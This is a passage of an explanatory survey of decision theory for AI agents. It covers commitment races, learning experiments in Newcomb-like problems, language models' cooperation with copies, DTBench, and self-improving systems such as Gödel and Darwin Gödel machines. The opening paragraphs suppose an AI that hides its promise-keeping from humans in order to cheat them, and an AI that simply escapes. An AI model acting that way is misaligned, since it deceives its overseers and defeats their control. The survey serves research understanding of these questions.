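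The AI could also arrange its mind so that only a superintelligence could tell whether it would keep its promise. It could then cooperate with more capable agents and still cheat the humans, who couldn't interpret the relevant part of its code. Soares adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify its promise could probably use the same understanding to build one that shared their values, and wouldn't need the bargain. He thinks that in reality the AI would simply escape.

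His argument is about human hopes, but it also applies to weaker AI systems. The gains from cooperation under LDT go to agents whose behaviour depends on what their partner would do, so an agent that can't assess its partner is in the same position as the rock, whatever decision theory it follows.

### Commitment races

If the agent that commits first gets the better deal, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents that choose purely by expected consequences give in to credible threats, because refusing would have worse consequences. They also make threats whenever they expect others to give in.

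The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has done the same. Suppose that going straight is worth 10 if the other driver swerves and −100 if there is a crash. Swerving is worth 5 if both swerve and 1 if only one does. If s is the probability that the other driver swerves, going straight is better when

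10s − 100(1 − s) > 5s + 1(1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 0.953. If a crash costs only 10, the threshold falls to about 0.69. Two drivers who are each 97% sure that the other will swerve both go straight and crash, though each acted reasonably given what it believed.

Agents that try to be fair can also end up in conflict. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs, here called A and B, that commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they are dividing $100, but B has no use for more than $50. A's solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, two thirds of the most that each could use. B's solution gives each of them $50. If A refuses less than $66.67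 and B refuses less than $50, no division satisfies both, and each considers the other a bully.

An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning about the other agent's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in clock time. An agent that thinks about its opponent before committing may discover that the opponent has already committed, and will then have a reason to give in. It might therefore do better by committing while it knows less, but this makes a disastrous commitment more likely.

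*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even a future superintelligence may not avoid this, because the incentive to commit applies early, when an AI may not yet be wise enough to choose its commitments well. Humans rarely make devastating threats, but they also can't bind themselves for life on a whim, as an AI could by changing its code. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution might keep slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

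Updateless agents face this problem too. An updateless agent can avoid some foolish commitments, because it can do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. But DiGiovanni points out that if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are back in a game of Chicken. Each chooses according to its prior, and their priors may not match.

Another proposal is to make commitments provisional for a fixed period, after which each agent confirms or withdraws its own based on what the others have done. This would prevent some accidents, but it could start a new race over the final decision. It also requires every agent to join the scheme before making any other commitment.

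### Wei Dai's doubts about UDT

Dai, who proposed UDT, wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure it was on the right track. One of his reasons is commitment races. Another is a case in which randomly paired agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. Most of the agents follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart.

Suppose 10% of the agents follow CDT, with the same payoffs as before. The UDT agents know that they all make the same choice. If they all cooperate, each gets 2 from another UDT agent and 0 from a CDT agent, or 1.8 on average. If they all defected, each would get 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and get 3 from UDT agents and 1 from one another, or 2.8 on average. A CDT agent in this population therefore has no reason to switch to UDT.

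Some commenters attributed this to the size of the groups rather than the quality of the theories. They argued that an agent always benefits from being mistaken for one whose choices match the majority's, and that a small group of UDT agents who could identify themselves as a minority might also defect against the rest. Dai replied that the situation isn't symmetrical. If CDT agents were in the majority, they would defect and a UDT minority would gain nothing, so CDT seems more stable under evolution, at least where agents can't see one another's decision theories.

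Another researcher argued that no decision theory can earn the most against every opponent. In Chicken, an agent with any sensible theory swerves against a rock that always goes straight. If one ideal theory settled every game, two agents using it would have to split the gains evenly, for example by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against the ideal agent than another ideal agent would. This argument counts against both Yudkowsky's extreme claim and CDT, because it means power over others depends partly on who else is in the population.

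### Whether an agent would correct its own decision theory

Early work at MIRI assumed that an AI that could improve itself would replace many of its flawed parts. A sceptic can ask why the AI wouldn't repair its decision theory too, once it noticed that it was losing money. Yudkowsky answers that self-improvement has several possible endpoints, and that which one an agent reaches depends on where it starts.

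The next table shows what CDT and EDT agents would install if they could rewrite themselves before facing Newcomb's problem, and what UDT does.

| Starting theory | Scan after the rewrite | Scan before the rewrite, contents unknown | Scan before the rewrite, box B already seen to be full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| UDT | One box | One box | One box |

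All three agree about the future but disagree about predictions that already exist, because each judges the rewrite by its own standard. None of them has made a mistake by its own standard, so more intelligence wouldn't remove the difference.

One commenter concluded that decision theories are more like values than like factual beliefs, and that intelligent agents needn't converge on one. Another thought this was too strong, because Bayesian agents with different priors converge under many conditions, though not all, and decision theories could too. In the table, the agents converge on every prediction that someone makes after the rewrite, which partly supports both commenters.

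An agent might also revise its decision theory by thinking philosophically about what decisions are, without using its current theory to judge the alternatives. Dai thinks an AI should ideally do this, but he worries that it would do it badly. For example, it might simulate a rival for too long and so give the rival a reason to commit to a harsh demand. In 2012 Yudkowsky objected to relying on an AI to answer philosophical questions that its designers can't answer, because the designers wouldn't know which procedure leads to the right answer. He compared this to programming, where someone who chooses a simple sorting algorithm should still understand the more sophisticated one, so that she knows what she is giving up.

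The table supports the engineering claim only for designers who care about the last two columns. If an AI will mostly face rivals that examine it after it has rewritten itself, CDT may be an adequate starting point. The hard cases are rivals that settled their policy earlier or are too far away for the AI to influence.

### How often agents meet copies or predictors

Soares argues that Newcomb-like problems are common among humans, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. A person's face may reveal that she is dishonest, and a job candidate who has decided to be bold will appear confident.

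DiGiovanni thinks these cases are mostly causal. Resolving before the interview to be bold makes the candidate look confident, which CDT can take into account. Someone who is already visibly nervous can't undo the impression by making one bold choice. He also uses the tickle defence. A person who already knows her own inclinations learns little more about them from her choice, so the choice is no longer evidence of how others see her.

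Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses a game in which quite a small correlation between players is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Twenty similar people each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. Suppose a player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by d. Cooperating then raises the player's expected payoff from the others by $38d but means giving up $5, so it pays if d is above about 0.13.

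Oesterheld nevertheless expects such reasoning to matter little in dealings between agents on Earth. People usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and ordinary causal cooperation seems more important. He thinks the reasoning matters mainly if the universe is large enough to contain many similar agents who can never interact, and if people care about what happens there. CDT's successor would ignore those agents, because no rewrite could affect them.

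Software can be copied exactly, so AI systems may meet copies of themselves far more often than humans do. One participant in the discussion of self-improvement said that he kept making bad predictions about groups of AI copies when he assumed they followed causal decision theory (CDT). Another replied that such predictions require only facts about how the AIs decide, not a better theory of how they should decide.

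Copies that want the same outcome can cooperate without LDT, like the prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence. Decision theory matters when the copies' goals conflict, for example when two companies use the same model to negotiate against each other. With the payoffs above, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice should cooperate only if the two choices match more than 75% of the time. The two companies would give their copies different instructions and information, so even identical models might not make the same choice that often.

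## Experiments on the decision theory that learning and selection produce

When two companies send copies of the same model to negotiate with each other, the model's way of deciding comes from training, which reinforces some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. Probably nobody chose a decision theory for it. Researchers have put simple learning algorithms into Newcomb-like problems to see which decision theory results, and have more recently tested language models.

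### Environments that respond to the policy

Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, so the experiment supports careful driving. But if a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Careful driving becomes slower than it was in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

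Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use this example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) to introduce the Newcomblike decision process. In an ordinary decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the agent's act. In a Newcomblike one, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which here gives a probability for each act. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, so the model also covers people who don't respond rationally.

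Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate Q(a) of how much reward each act brings. In a problem with a single step, a learner that takes act a and receives reward r updates its estimate to

Q(a) ← (1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r

where α is the learning rate. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the act with the highest estimate and otherwise explores. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), so it concentrates on the best act as the temperature β falls. Neither algorithm contains a causal model or any explicit counterfactuals.

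In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not how its random choice will turn out. If the policy takes only box B with probability x, the predictor fills box B with probability x. With the usual prizes, the average rewards are 1,000,000x for taking only box B and 1,000,000x + 1,000 for taking both:

| Probability x of one-boxing | Average for only box B | Average for both boxes | Average for the policy |
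|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row, so a learner that changes its policy gradually, and whose estimates keep up with the changes, takes both boxes more and more often. Each change lowers what it earns, and it ends up with $1,000. It arrives at CDT's choice because exploration varies the act while the policy the predictor responds to stays the same.

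### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every act the agent might take under it has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent that always took one box would earn $1,000,000 each time, but it would have earned more on any one occasion by taking both.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes almost only the acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy converged but kept taking an inferior act, the learner would come to estimate that act as worse than another and change its policy. Standard learning algorithms meet the accuracy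 condition if they never stop exploring, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment whose response varies continuously with the policy.

If the learner stops exploring, only a weaker result holds: all the acts it keeps taking must be equally good. A learner that always takes one box satisfies this because it takes only one act. It can settle on one-boxing because it no longer discovers the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes. This makes the learner richer, although the same kind of ignorance loses money for the agent that always takes $5 bills.

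Ratifiable policies aren't always good. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent that follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because a learner that tries a while its opponent plays b gets nothing. The learner can therefore get stuck with half of what it could have earned.

In symmetric games against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect. So if the learner keeps exploring and the twins randomise independently, value learning can settle only on defection.

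### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy learner's policy never converges in Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, where surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, and the learner can't follow it because an ε-greedy policy always favours one city.

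A softmax learner can learn to randomise between the two cities. Bell and colleagues tested this in a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so that the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling schedules. The learner reliably found the right probabilities as long as its temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem whose only ratifiable policy chooses each act equally often. Learning pushes a softmax learner away from that policy when it is close, and they prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

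They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would produce only draws, which is the best possible average, while playing each move equally often averages −3. But a learner that mostly plays rock learns that paper usually wins, because its opponent mostly plays rock too. It switches to paper, and then to scissors for the same reason. In five runs, ε-greedy learners kept changing the move they played most, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that such learners never converge, even in how often they play each move, but they haven't proved it.

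The convergence theorem also allows for a learner that mostly takes one box in Newcomb's problem without ever settling on a policy. Bell and colleagues use 10 for the prize in box B and 5 for the sure reward. Suppose an ε-greedy learner rates each act by its average reward so far, starts by taking one box, and rarely explores. One-boxing yields about 10. An exploratory two-boxing yields 15, so the learner switches to two-boxing. The predictor responds to the new policy by leaving box B empty, so the next two-boxing yields only 5. The average for two-boxing falls to 10, and the learner soon returns to one-boxing. Because each exploratory two-boxing leads to only about one more, the learner still takes one box most of the time. A learner that started by taking both boxes would probably continue, because box B would usually be empty when it tried one-boxing. The same algorithm can therefore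 earn very different amounts depending on where it starts.

### Predictors that foresee the act

Suppose the predictor foresees the actual act with 99% accuracy, including the result of any random choice. One-boxing then earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing earns $11,000. The learner from the first example now learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process, because the reward depends only on the act.

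*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner ends up following EDT if it follows the law of effect, which means repeating whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. The average reward that has followed an act approaches the expected reward conditional on that act, and EDT chooses the act for which this is highest. The learner can always observe what has followed each kind of choice, even though nobody can observe what would have happened after a different one.

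*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* doesn't contradict this, although its learners take both boxes. In both cases the learner estimates the average reward that follows each act. If the predictor foresees the act, the act is strong evidence about what is in box B. If the predictor knows only the policy, the act is no further evidence about the box once the policy is fixed, so even an evidential agent that knew its policy would take both boxes.

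A learner could also assign values to whole policies. It might always take one box for a week, always take both boxes the next week, and compare its earnings. It would then learn to take one box from either predictor. Bell and colleagues point to recent work on learning to predict a policy's value as a way to avoid their learners' failures, though they don't know how practical it is.

An early paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), tested unmodified learning algorithms in a robot version of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned to choose whichever act had the highest expected utility. The paper concluded that the resulting decisions depend most on what designers reward and how they structure the rewards.

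When a program makes random choices, a predictor that has only its code can work out its policy, meaning the probability of each act. To predict the act itself, the predictor also needs the random seed, the number from which the program generates those choices. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor without the seed more realistic for AI.

The random seed also matters for copies. A commenter on Redwood Research's *reward seekers will probably behave* discussed the argument that ordinary reinforcement learning encourages CDT because it randomises acts independently of everything else. The commenter suggested training twins that share their random choices, so that they always act alike. A twin that cooperated would then always have a cooperating partner, so the twins would learn to cooperate.

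| Training setup | What value learning favours |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor knows the policy | Both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor foresees the act | Only box B |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, independent random choices | Defecting |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, shared random choices | Cooperating |

Training can therefore produce a decision rule that nobody designed, and the rule depends on the setup. This counts against the simplest form of the engineering claim, since a developer doesn't have to write a decision theory into the system. But a developer who decides whether copies share a seed may be choosing between decision theories without realising it.

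The source of the reward also matters. In *Approval-directed agency*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent rewarded by an overseer and finds that both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's can affect what the agent does. For example, in Newcomb's problem, an overseer who can't see inside box B might reward each choice by her own estimate of its value. If she reasons causally, she rewards two-boxing more, and a learner that repeats whatever has been rewarded will take both boxes.

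### Selection in simulated populations

Evolution could also favour a decision theory without anyone intending it. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated 10,000 agents playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as CDT agents would, and the rest follow FDT.

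Before each game, an agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents combine this signal with each type's share of the population to decide whether to cooperate. At first they cooperate only with opponents that the signal identifies as FDT agents. Topper calculates that in the first generation an FDT agent earns 6.8 on average, a CDT agent 6.1 and a cooperator 3.1.

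Each generation plays 100 rounds. The simulation then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, removes 1%, favouring low earners, and gives 0.1% a new type at random. FDT came to dominate here and in six more runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. FDT agents began to take over when the signal was right about 65% of the time.

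Topper also started a population with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT still won, and he concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion while FDT is not. But he reports that the FDT agents began to cooperate with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size. Before that, both groups defected and earned the same, so FDT's share must have grown through random mutation. When Topper turned mutation off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

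The claim that FDT can't be invaded depends on which types are in the simulation. Suppose we add a mimic that gives off the same signals as an FDT agent but always defects. In a population of FDT agents, a rare mimic would meet cooperation 90% of the time and earn

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

while the FDT agents would earn 6.7 from one another. Mimics would therefore spread, at least until FDT agents adjusted to them. Wei Dai's example, in which nobody can tell UDT and CDT agents apart, shows the same weakness. A simple program that cooperated whenever the signal matched its own type would also have earned as much as FDT did in the first generation, without any reasoning about counterfactuals.

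Topper's second simulation uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Box A holds 1,000, box B may hold 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT quickly takes over. With these prizes, one-boxing is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 53%. FDT also quickly dominated in three of six runs with random prizes and accuracies, and the lowest accuracy among those three was about 69%.

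Selection in this simulation favours the group with the higher average payoff, so it can't settle whether average payoff is the right standard for judging a decision. The agents also start with their decision theories built in, so the simulations show which of the supplied rules would spread, but not whether evolution would produce FDT.

### How language models treat similar players

Language models learn from human text and then from further training, which makes their decisions harder to predict. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level.

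When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated by somewhere between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, but never above that. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

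Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to classify the models' written reasoning at scale. In every setting, the models treated their own payoff as an important consideration and rarely considered the players' total payoff. As the similarity rose, more of the reasoning appealed to the idea that similar players will make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as CDT recommends.

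Models that reasoned about similarity usually treated the similarity score, b, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They also had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. Suppose the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 0.5. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating is still worth 2b but defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b), so cooperating is better only when b is above 0.75. Most models made the first assumption, and a few examples used the second.

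Kundu and colleagues turn the first kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A shared strategy is stable if no player would gain by switching to another one, given that each other player would make the same switch with probability b. This is a Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 only the strategy that is best when everyone follows it is stable. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 0.5. The concept resembles the embedded best responses of Meulemans and colleagues, but here the agent is given the similarity in its prompt and doesn't have to learn it.

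Some results are hard to reconcile with careful reasoning. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. When models read another model's reasoning and judged for themselves how similar it was to their own, they consistently rated the similarity as high. That made cooperation more reliable in the experiments, but a model that overestimates its similarity to others is easy to exploit.

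These experiments test the choices a model makes from a description. The model reads that another player is 90% similar to it, but it doesn't play many such games and adjust to the results. An agent that learned from its actual payoffs might behave differently, as Bell and colleagues' learners do when the predictor's information changes.

### What language models say about decision theory

Language models answer more uniformly when people ask them about decision theory directly. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 LessWrong post, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. An informal test in early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found that Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4, Gemini 3 and three other models all favoured one-boxing and would smoke in the smoking lesion case.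 FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence.

Older models gave similar answers. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in 2025 that o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and others said they would take one box. A reader suggested that the models had partly picked this up from LessWrong, because some of them called the predictor "Omega", as people on that site do. If so, the answers show which arguments were in the training data, and a model might not act on those arguments.

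The most systematic test is DTBench, which began as a dataset that Oesterheld and co-authors described in 2024. Epoch AI describes the current version as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. Anthropic includes these capability questions in an index of conceptual reasoning. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answer. Keeping the two kinds separate matters because a model can understand what CDT recommends and still disagree with it.

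The 2024 work mainly found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation alone can't show whether better reasoning leads to EDT, because more capable models also differ from weaker ones in their training data and in how their developers trained them.

The attitude scores also need careful interpretation. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the EDT answer. She thinks EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT wouldn't explain the disagreement there. She left out another 16 questions on which a model can give the "CDT" answer without accepting CDT. One of these, quoted in *opus 4 7 part 1 the model card*, asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave more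 like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counted as a CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also think the assistant has no such duty.

### Training a model to defect against its copies

A model's statements and actions can change together. The post on Kimi describes training Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Kimi K2.6 was one of the models that cooperated with similar players in Kundu and colleagues' tests. In one version of the dilemma, two copies of the model each run a market stall and decide whether to keep the standard price (cooperate) or cut it (defect). Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1.

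For each version, the model produced a group of 16 answers. The training graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above the group's average. Suppose that eight answers cooperate and eight defect. The grades are:

- cooperating: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) ÷ 15 = −0.07
- defecting: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely. The same happens with any other mixture of the two. Training compares acts while the model's policy stays fixed, as the learner in the first example does when it drifts towards two-boxing. It never compares one group with another, so it doesn't favour cooperation even though a group that always cooperated would average 1 and one that always defected would average 0.

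Training Kimi on choices also changed its answers to abstract questions. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered "yes" in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 after.

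The change depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered "no" in all 20 attempts after training, just as it had before. It usually ended its reasoning by agreeing with LessWrong that cooperation is rational. Kimi's answer depends on whether the question mentions LessWrong, so it doesn't have a settled view about decision theory, even if training has made one answer more common.

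The experiment used a deliberately simple setup that made the effect easy to produce. According to the post, developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on problems that so directly resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. Training with many interacting agents could create similar pressure on a much larger scale, though it might be weaker and less consistent. Developers might be able to reverse the effect easily by training the model towards the decision theory they want.

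## Self-improvement with and without a model of oneself

Developers who train a model towards a particular decision theory change it from outside, so the model doesn't need to know anything about itself. A system that improved itself could work in much the same way, or it could read its own code, predict what a change would do, and decide whether to make it. How much it has to know about itself depends on how it chooses between changes.

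### Four routes to self-improvement

In evolution, genomes vary at random, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. No organism has to know what its genome contains. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is less random. A training program adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the network's error. The program needs access to the weights, but the network doesn't have to represent them, and the program doesn't have to represent itself.

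A system can improve itself by proposing changes to its own code and testing them. It must be able to read and edit the code, but it doesn't have to predict whether a change will help. A system that accepts only changes it can prove useful needs a formal description of itself. An agent that designs a successor better at making decisions than itself can't foresee what the successor will decide.

| Route | What determines whether a change stays | What the system must represent about itself |
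|---|---|---|
| Blind selection | Survival, or a lower error | Nothing |
| Propose and test | Scores on a test | Its code, as a file it can edit |
| Proof-based rewriting | A proof that the change is useful | Its hardware, software and goal, in formal terms |
| Trusted successor | The agent's confidence in the successor | Its own goal, and how the successor will reason about it |

### The Gödel machine

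Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known proof-based design in 2003, in *Gödel Machines*. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. Schmidhuber's short history of AI, *2006* (2007), describes its parts. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a program that searches for proofs.
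2. Its software includes axioms that describe the hardware, the original software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function such as expected future reward.
3. The proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each made up of a proof and a program that would rewrite some of the machine's software.
4. It looks for a pair in which the proof shows that running the program now would lead to more utility than continuing to search.
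5. When it finds one, the machine runs the program. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine expects a total utility of 100 if it never changes. One rewrite would raise this to 110. Searching further would find a rewrite worth 130 but use up time worth 25, leaving 105. The machine should accept the first rewrite, but only after proving that 110 is more than 105.

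This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he argues that the machine can't get stuck at a local maximum, because it has already proved that waiting for an alternative isn't worthwhile. The guarantee depends on accurate axioms. If they describe the hardware wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. The machine also ignores every useful change whose benefit it can't prove, though programmers routinely make such changes.

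The machine has a model of itself, but it also needs counterfactuals, because it has to compare rewriting itself with continuing to search, and it will do only one of them. If its designer used CDT's counterfactuals, the machine would have reason to turn itself into Son-of-CDT, the mixed rule that CDT agents install in their successors. A better proof searcher would only help it find more rewrites that count as improvements under CDT.

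### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that is better at finding proofs. Both use the same proof system T, and the successor will act only after it has proved in T that the act is safe. The agent can't check the successor's acts one by one, because it doesn't know what a better reasoner will think of. It would like to use a general argument:

1. The successor performs an act only if T proves that the act is safe.
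2. If T proves that an act is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does is safe.

Step 2 has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular act only if T can already prove that the act is safe. The agent therefore has to find each safety proof itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's inability to trust its successor the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it creates successors that share its important properties, and those successors do the same. A Gödel machine meets the obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites that the new version will choose. It can still accept a rewrite that speeds up one calculation by a known amount, because the proof that the rewrite is worthwhile doesn't rely on the new version's judgement.

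The agent could adopt a stronger proof system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It could then trust a successor that uses T. But that successor could trust only agents that use a system weaker than T, so each generation would have to give up an assumption. An agent that started with ten such assumptions would run out after ten generations.

The agent can instead require only that its successor follow the rule "act only on proofs in T", which it can check by reading the successor's code. It then has to assume without proof that T is reliable, and no later generation can switch to a better proof system.

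The obstacle may matter less for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it doesn't apply to such agents. Armstrong didn't show that they would trust their successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

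The more changes an agent will make to itself, the more confident it needs to be in each one. In an online discussion of the obstacle, one participant considered a human mind running as software that modifies itself a billion times. To keep the total risk of a disastrous change below about 1%, the average risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. The participant doubted that ordinary human reasoning could achieve this, and thought that most of the changes would need formally verified proofs. The calculation assumes that nobody can undo a bad change.

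### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent, but a tool designed for one set-up can confuse an agent in another. The system they built doesn't need such proofs because it can discard bad changes.

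Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which is a language model plus the code that tells it how to work. The language model never changes. The system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every agent has some chance of selection.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
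3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive begins with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were to the agent's tools, such as letting it view part of a file instead of the whole file. Others were to how it worked, such as making several attempts and having a language model choose the best.

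Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In one comparison, the original agent made all the edits, even after other agents had become better at coding. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another, the system had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. One bad edit then made later improvements harder, whereas the full system could recover. On SWE-bench, the best agent's line of descent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended the line before it produced the best agent.

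The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive turns self-modification into what Demski calls a selection process. An agent that edits its only copy is a control process, and has to predict what would happen after each possible edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine can try an edit, measure the result and go back to the parent agent, so it doesn't have to reason about what an edit would do or trust its successors. People still have to trust the tests and the program that runs the loop, neither of which the agents can change.

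### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems changed how the loop chooses parents and edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers an agent's entire clade (the agent and all its descendants). This matters because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this clade measure could simulate a Gödel machine, though a real system can only estimate that value.

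*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) focuses on the edits. Earlier systems usually based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, often a recent failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares results across tasks and lines of descent before making an edit.

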